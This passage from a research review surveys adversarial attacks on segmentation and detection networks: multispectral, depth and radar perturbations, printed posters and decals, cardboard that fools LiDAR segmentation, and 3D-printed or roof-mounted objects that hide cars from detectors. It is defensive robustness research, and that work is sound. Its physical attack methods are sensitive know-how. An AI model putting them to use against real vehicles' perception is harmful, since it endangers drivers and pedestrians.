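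Liu and colleagues' main comparison with other methods lists PAIF at 56.5% on clean images and 36.1% under attack, but these scores come from differently trained versions, and no single version achieved both. The attack ran for only five steps, and the adversarial training used equal shares of clean and attacked images. Halmosi and colleagues found that colour-image networks trained on such a mixture collapsed under stronger attacks, so PAIF needs re-testing under stronger attacks too. The later paper *A²RNet* (2024) reports that its blending network, trained on attacked images, gives better segmentation under attack than earlier methods.

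Liu and colleagues argue that blending the images first can filter out a perturbation, whereas merging features lets it through. After standard adversarial training, three networks that merge features scored between 11.8% and 18.6% at 4/255, while PAIF's design scored 32.8% with the same kind of training. The comparison doesn't include the three networks' scores on clean images, so their low scores may instead reflect poor learning from attacked images.

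### Depth images

A depth image stores a distance for every pixel, much like a range image from a laser scanner. The available attacks on depth data target networks that classify a single object, so they are not evidence about segmentation. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023) studied a network that combines colour with depth. They found that the depth features were more robust than the colour features, and that changing the colours alone was enough to defeat the combined network.

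The depth branch's greater robustness fits the results on coloured point clouds, where colours were easier to exploit than coordinates. Zheng and colleagues compared the layers within each branch and found that those in the depth branch compute more similar features. They take this similarity as a sign that the branch computes a simpler function with fewer weak spots, which would explain its robustness. The similarity and the robustness occur together in their tests, but this does not prove that one causes the other.

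Their network takes surface normals as input, which software computes from the distances. Each pixel's normal is three numbers that describe which way the surface faces. An attacker who changes these numbers independently can create a combination that no surface could have, and the same problem arises with the channels of a range image.

### Near-infrared and radar images

Many aerial and satellite images include near-infrared light, which attackers can treat as one more colour. *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) attacks segmentation networks whose three input channels are near-infrared, red and green. Its Mixup-Attack pushes the network's early features towards those of a blend of ten other images. On aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, perturbations computed on an FCN-8s had a success rate of 66% on that network and 71% on a U-Net. FGSM reached 22% and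 19%, much of which is probably ordinary error, since even the weakest attacks reached about 17%. All three channels shared one perturbation budget, so the experiment does not show whether the near-infrared channel helped or hindered the attacker.

In *Adversarial Example Generation With Pseudo-Siamese Adversarial Generative Networks*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked two kinds of remote-sensing image together and found that the two perturbations can work against each other, much as pixels compete. They trained one generator per input, with a loss that encourages agreement between the two. The attack lowered the accuracy of a U-Net from 81.9% to 0.2% and of a DeepLabv3 from 82.2% to 4.2%. The networks were also vulnerable to attacks on only one input.

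Radar has had less attention. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) warps radar images instead of adding a value to each pixel, but it targets networks that recognise objects such as vehicles, not segmentation networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models for Inland Water Body Segmentation* (Kothari, Murali and colleagues, 2025) studies segmentation in satellite radar images of the Amazon basin, but its "adversarial attacks" are errors added to the training labels that shrink or widen the marked rivers. The U-Net tolerated a moderate amount of label error, but this does not show how it would respond to a perturbed radar image.

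*Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models* (2023) also tests attacks that tamper with training data. Networks that combined colour and near-infrared were the most accurate but the least robust in its tests, so the extra channel did not protect against that threat either.

### Producing the change in front of the sensor

Without access to the stored data, an attacker can change only what the sensor measures.

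| Data | Computed attacks on segmentation | What the attacker would have to alter |
|---|---|---|
| CT and MRI volumes | Yes | Tissue, or the scanner's measurements |
| Thermal images | Yes | Heat given off by surfaces |
| Depth images | Object recognition only | Shape and position of surfaces |
| Near-infrared images | Yes | Reflection of visible and infrared light |
| Radar images | Object recognition only | Reflection of radio waves |

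CT gives an attacker the least freedom. The scanner calculates its volume from X-rays taken at many angles, so disturbing one measurement affects a whole line of voxels. To apply the voxel-by-voxel pattern that PGD computes, an attacker would have to edit the file between the scanner and the segmentation software. Zheng and colleagues limited their patch attacks to colour because, they point out, an attacker would have to build physical objects to change the depth data.

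Clothing can affect both channels of a colour-thermal system, but it needs a separate pattern for each. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) places the colour and thermal patterns on different parts of the fabric. In digital tests, clothing rendered on 3D human models fooled several colour-thermal detectors, which draw boxes around people. The result does not show that the same clothing would change a segmentation network's label map.

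Visible and near-infrared light are harder to control separately, because one coat of paint determines the reflection of both. Equal changes in the two channels can also be unrealistic: *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks* (2023) notes that snow is dark in infrared. *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (2021) builds this limit into an attack by allowing only mixtures of real paints:

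p = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ, with wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Here cⱼ lists how strongly paint j reflects each band of light, wⱼ is its share of the mixture, and p is the mixture's reflectance. Suppose one paint reflects 20% of red light and 80% of near-infrared, and another reflects 60% and 40%. An equal mixture reflects 40% of the red and 60% of the near-infrared. No mixture of these two paints reflects 40% of the red and 30% of the near-infrared, although PGD could write those values into a stored image.

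The target was a network that decides whether a satellite image contains cloud, and the tests were digital. Using all the available bands protected the network well. Extra channels may therefore help more against an attacker who can only use paint than they helped MFNet against one who could edit the thermal and colour values freely.

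## Physical tests with cameras and laser scanners

Researchers have also attacked networks by changing the scene in front of the sensor. For cameras, patterns printed on posters disturb the label map mainly around the poster and lose their effect with distance. For laser scanners, ordinary cardboard placed at computed positions fooled segmentation networks in real drives. Attacks with specially shaped objects have targeted object detection instead, and some have been carried out only in simulation.

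### Why a full-image perturbation cannot be printed

A full-image perturbation changes every pixel, including those that show the sky, moving cars and pedestrians, and an attacker cannot paint most of these. Even on a surface the attacker controls, distance, light and the camera alter the pattern before it reaches the network.

Suppose a poster 2 metres wide spans 220 pixels when the car is 20 metres away, and the attacker prints 220 columns on it that are alternately 8 steps lighter and 8 steps darker than the background. At 40 metres the poster spans 110 pixels, so each pixel covers one light and one dark column, and the two cancel. Shade that halves the light roughly halves the difference between the columns, unless the camera compensates. According to *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), perturbations fitted to one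 image do not work on images from other angles or in other light.

Physical attacks therefore usually give up invisibility. An adversarial patch is a conspicuous pattern of limited size that can use any printable colour. To compute one, the attacker pastes a patch δ into stored images:

x′ = (1 − α) ⊙ x + α ⊙ T(δ)

The mask α is 1 where the patch covers the scene and 0 elsewhere, and T is a random change of size, position or brightness. The attacker applies expectation over transformation (EOT) to the patch by raising the average loss over many images and many draws of T.

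### From stored images to a street poster

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) tested patches on images from the Cityscapes dataset, in a driving simulator and on a real street. They focused on ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, which are fast enough for live video.

Their loss ignores the pixels under the patch and divides the rest into correctly and wrongly labelled ones. The attack scales the gradient of each group to the same length before combining them:

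g = γ · g_correct / ‖g_correct‖ + (1 − γ) · g_wrong / ‖g_wrong‖

Here γ is the share of pixels outside the patch that still have the correct label. If 80% are still correct, the weights are 0.8 for the correct pixels and 0.2 for the wrong ones. As more labels flip, weight shifts to the wrong pixels. SegPGD shifts weight in the same direction, but on a fixed schedule. Against ICNet, this loss converged after about 25 passes through the training images, while ordinary cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200.

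The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes for patches of 300 × 600 pixels, which cover about 9% of the image.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch with EOT | Patch without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78 | 60 | 38 | 28 |
| BiSeNet | 69 | 54 | 19 | 5 |
| DDRNet | 78 | 65 | 45 | 9 |
| PSPNet | 79 | 67 | 1 | 0 |

Patches without EOT did the most damage because the attack could fit them to a single position in the image. Nesti and colleagues also put the patches on virtual billboards of 3.75 × 7.5 metres in the CARLA simulator and rendered the scene from many viewpoints, where that advantage disappeared. Across three networks and three locations, patches without EOT never lowered mIoU by more than 2 points compared with a random patch, while patches with EOT lowered it by 1 to 10 points.

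A third type of patch, computed from the billboard's exact position relative to the camera, lowered mIoU by 2 to 13 points. An attacker would need a detailed 3D model of the street to compute one. The billboards did not necessarily fill as much of the image as the pasted patches, so the smaller effect in CARLA cannot be attributed to greater realism alone.

For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 images from a car in their own city, computed an EOT patch for ICNet and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. They compared the results only in pictures and did not report mIoU. The optimised poster changed the labels over a significant area, while a random poster did not. Parts of the image far from the poster kept their labels, and the effect weakened as the poster got farther from the camera.

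Nesti and colleagues conclude that such attacks are much less effective in the real world, and question whether the attacks are relevant in practice. But their outdoor evidence is thin, because they tested one network with a poster about a fourteenth of the area of the simulated billboards. A larger poster might have been more effective.

### Targeted patches and a drive towards the poster

In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, the same group (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to targeted attacks and pairs of patches. They tried to make the networks label road as pavement and pedestrians as the class of their surroundings. The next table gives the IoU of the attacked class on Cityscapes before and after the attack, first with patches fitted to one image and then with patches that had to work on every image.

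| Attack | Patches fitted to | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road to pavement | One image | 96 → 81 | 96 → 7 | 97 → 0 |
| Road to pavement | All images | 98 → 94 | 98 → 37 | 98 → 12 |
| Hide pedestrians | One image | 48 → 19 | 56 → 30 | 65 → 26 |
| Hide pedestrians | All images | 76 → 73 | 85 → 70 | 89 → 88 |

A poster on a street has to work from many viewpoints and with pedestrians in different places, so the rows for all images are closer to a real attack. In those rows, the patches hardly hid pedestrians from ICNet or DDRNet, even though this was still a digital test. Making the networks label road as pavement worked much better on two of the three, perhaps because the road is in roughly the same place in every image.

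Rossolini and colleagues also filmed a printed poster while driving toward it. For each frame, they covered the poster with white pixels, ran ICNet again, and counted how many labels outside the poster changed. Less than 15% changed in the early frames, and the share increased as the car came closer. This measure is imperfect because a white rectangle can also influence the surrounding labels.

They tested a detector on the same film that looks for unusually strong activations inside the network. It raised an alarm in two of the later frames but missed an earlier one in which the poster had visibly disturbed several areas. An attacker who knows about the detector can keep the activations low, but in digital tests the patches that escaped detection also did less damage.

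Two other studies did not test their attacks on a real street. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises patches as manhole covers and tests them in simulation against networks that segment a driving scene or estimate its depth. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) used a printed patch to make a network label a real cylinder as a cube, in a scene that contained only simple shapes.

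### Why the damage stays near the patch

The most recent printed-patch study looks at vehicles from the air. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, published in September, computed patterns for the roofs of vehicles and limited them to colours that a particular printer could reproduce. They also allowed for the detail that a camera loses at altitude. The number of printed points that fall within one image pixel is

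ρ = R · g / s

where R is the number of points across the decal, s its width and g the width of ground that one pixel covers. For 256 points across 2 metres, with 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, ρ is 7.2. The camera averages about seven points in each direction into one pixel, so any finer pattern is lost.

In simulation, the decal's success against a SegFormer network depended strongly on altitude. In images taken from almost directly above, the decal succeeded 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres and 4% of the time at 50 to 63 metres. Across all views, it succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size, so much of its overall success came from covering part of the vehicle.

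Shrestha and colleagues also investigated why the pattern had so little effect beyond its own edges. On 24 simulated images of two pickup trucks, they compared decals computed for a single image with decals that had to work on every vehicle. The table shows how many vehicle pixels outside the decal lost their label.

| Decal computed for | Any colours | Printable design |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 47.0% | 26.2% |
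| Every vehicle | 6.5% | 3.0% |

Restricting the design to something printable roughly halved the effect, but requiring one decal to work everywhere cut it by a factor of seven to nine. That requirement may also explain why the street posters mostly affected their immediate surroundings. Because the requirement weakens the effect so much, a picture in which a patch corrupts the whole label map is poor evidence of a practical attack if the patch was fitted to that one picture.

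Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal, stuck it on two model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. They could not measure the effect on segmentation, because the network segmented the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 photographs without the decal. A detector found the vehicles reliably, and the decal failed against it in all 21 pairs of photographs taken from simulated heights within the intended range. With so few pairs, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, so the result is consistent with the 12.1% they report in simulation.

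### Cardboard that fools LiDAR segmentation

A laser scanner measures shape, so an object can change the scan without having any pattern on its surface. In *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) attacked segmentation with simple objects such as cardboard and road signs. They describe the study as the first physically realisable attack on LiDAR segmentation with real-world tests.

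What the attack optimises is the position of the objects. Zhu, Miao and colleagues, in *Demo* (2022), describe a set-up with a 64-beam scanner on the roof of a car and cardboard on poster stands. An algorithm chose the positions in advance from scans recorded with a similar scanner. The attack had two possible goals:

- hide a parked vehicle from the network as the car with the scanner drives towards it
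- make the network label the road ahead as vegetation, with cardboard only at the roadside.

A 1-metre-square board 10 metres away would return about 430 points on a 64 × 2048 grid with a 28-degree vertical field of view, so the attack adds far more than a small perturbation. The points need no correction for beam geometry or hidden surfaces, because a real scanner measured them.

The boards do not touch the part of the road whose label changes. Except where a board blocks its beams, the scanner still measures the same road surface, so the new labels must come from how the network uses surrounding points. Nakka and Salzmann found a similar effect in photographs, where changes to the background altered the labels of cars and people.

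The 2021 paper's abstract gives a success rate of more than 90% in real driving environments, but it does not define success. For a hidden vehicle, success could mean that most of its points were mislabeled in one scan, or that the vehicle stayed hidden throughout the approach. The second would be much harder and more dangerous. The demo describes the parked vehicle as continuously hidden but gives no rates.

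The attacker must also know the location, have scans from a similar sensor, and have time to set up the boards. In the first scenario, the attacker may also park the vehicle that the attack is meant to hide. People and cameras can easily see cardboard on a road, and a wrong label map may not lead to a crash, since a driving system may have other ways of noticing an obstacle. Even so, the attack is the most direct evidence that physical objects built by an attacker can make LiDAR segmentation fail.

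### Shapes computed through a simulated scanner

The next two studies tested attacks on detection, so their success rates do not apply to segmentation. The studies do show how an attacker can use gradients and still stay within the limits of a scanner.

LidarAdv, the 2019 attack by Cao and colleagues, represents the object as a mesh of small triangles. It moves the corners of the triangles and recomputes the scan after each change. Each simulated point lies where its beam first meets a surface, so moving one corner usually shifts several points together, each along its own beam. The simulated scanner is differentiable, so the attack can use the gradient of the detector's loss to choose how to move the corners. Another term in the loss keeps the surface smooth enough to manufacture.

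Cao and colleagues started from a cube and used the beam directions from a real scan. Objects 50 centimetres across escaped detection by Baidu's Apollo software in 71% of 45 combinations of position and orientation, and objects 75 centimetres across escaped in 51%. With a search that didn't use gradients, the rates were 62% and 36%, respectively.

They then 3D-printed an object designed to go undetected from several positions and drove past it in a car carrying a laser scanner. Apollo missed the object in all 36 frames around the target position, and missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames. Frames from one drive are similar, so these are not 36 separate tests, but the difference is still large.

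Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, tried to hide a whole car by putting an object on its roof. One shape had to work on every car in KITTI and be at most about 1.4 metres long and wide and 1 metre high. They tested it on 6,544 cars in recorded scans, using a simulated scanner to generate the object's points, and did not build the object itself.

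The attack hid 77% of the cars from PIXOR, which uses voxels, and 81% from a version of PIXOR with a different voxel input. It hid 58% from PointPillar and 32% from PointRCNN, which processes raw points. A car counted as hidden if no predicted box overlapped its true box with an IoU above 0.7, so the success rate could include cars that were detected with a less accurate box, such as one with an IoU of 0.6.

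Everyday objects on the roof also hid cars in simulation. An unmodified sofa hid 23% of the cars from PIXOR, and deforming its surface by up to 3 centimetres while also changing its position and angle raised this to 69%. For a chair, the rate rose only from 14% to 23%. The result for the unmodified sofa matters even without an attacker, because people carry furniture on their cars.

Retraining the detector made the attack much less effective. After Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random shapes on car roofs, a new attack computed against the retrained detector hid 14% of the cars. Adversarial training lowered this to 11%, with almost no loss of precision on ordinary scans. The random shapes worked nearly as well, which suggests that much of the original weakness came from a lack of training examples with roof cargo.

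### What laser interference can add

Light from another laser can make a scanner record echoes from surfaces that do not exist. Sun and colleagues limit such an attacker to 200 fake points, which is about twice the number a scanner records from a pedestrian 20 metres away, but a tenth of the number it records from an unobstructed car at close range. The limit covers only added points, so it does not show how many real points interference could remove.

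Tu and colleagues add that fake points are difficult to keep consistent while the scanner moves. A cardboard box does not have this problem, because the scanner measures it correctly from every position. Neither study measured the effect of interference on segmentation.

### When a car uses both sensors

A camera and a laser scanner fail for different reasons, so each may be able to correct the other, depending on how the system combines their outputs. To hide an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both sensors if the system accepts a detection from either one, but only one sensor if the system requires both to detect it.

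Abdelfattah and colleagues attacked Frustum-PointNet, a detector that works in two stages. A camera network first draws a box around each car in the image. A second network then locates the car among the laser points in the direction of that box. If the camera network misses the car, the second network never processes the car's laser points, however clear the scan is.

The attack placed one object, at most 80 centimetres across, on the roof of each car in the KITTI dataset. The object's shape targeted the laser scanner, and its colours targeted the camera. The table gives the average precision of car detection at three levels of difficulty, which depend on how much of the car other objects hide.

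| Attack | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 83.6 | 76.2 |
| Shape only | 37.4 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Colours only | 51.9 | 36.0 | 31.5 |
| Both | 27.5 | 22.7 | 19.2 |

Neither sensor compensated when the other failed. In the shape-only test, the system received the true image boxes, so even a perfect camera network could not have corrected the LiDAR stage. Colours alone did more damage than shape alone when other objects partly hid the cars. Attacking both sensors did the most damage, but it required a single object with separately optimised shape and colours.

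These tests were all run in simulation and did not include an ordinary object of the same size for comparison, so some of the loss may come simply from the unusual cargo, as it did with Tu and colleagues' sofa. The result is also weak evidence about systems that process both sensors in parallel. In MFNet, a colour-thermal network that does this, the untouched thermal image prevented part of the damage from small perturbations but almost none from large ones.

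### How the physical evidence compares with digital tests

In digital tests, researchers can use hundreds of labelled images, repeat the attack with different settings and compare it with random noise of the same size. They can rarely do this outdoors. Nesti and colleagues had trouble finding a street corner that was both quiet and easy for the network to segment, and the weather changed during the day. Their footage had no human labels, so they could not calculate an mIoU to compare with the simulator results.

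| Study | Task | What the researchers built | Main physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesti and colleagues | Camera segmentation | Poster | Wrong labels near the poster, no mIoU |
| Rossolini and colleagues | Camera segmentation | Poster | Effect grew during one approach |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Camera detection | Decals on model vehicles | No success in 21 pairs |
| Zhu and colleagues | LiDAR segmentation | Cardboard on stands | Over 90% success |
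| Cao and colleagues | LiDAR detection | 3D-printed object | Missed in all 36 frames |
| Tu and colleagues | LiDAR detection | Nothing | None |
| Abdelfattah and colleagues | Camera-LiDAR detection | Nothing | None |

Physical tests can show that an attacker can change a car's input without access to its computer, which digital tests cannot show. Zhu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues did this with objects that a real scanner measured. Their results are therefore better evidence of what could happen on a street than results from moving stored points by a few centimetres, although the digital tests covered more scans and networks.

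Failed physical attacks are harder to interpret. A poster may have little effect because the network is robust, the printer is poor, the budget is small or the street was badly chosen. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need around 100 usable pairs of photographs to distinguish a success rate of 12% from zero, about five times as many as they had.
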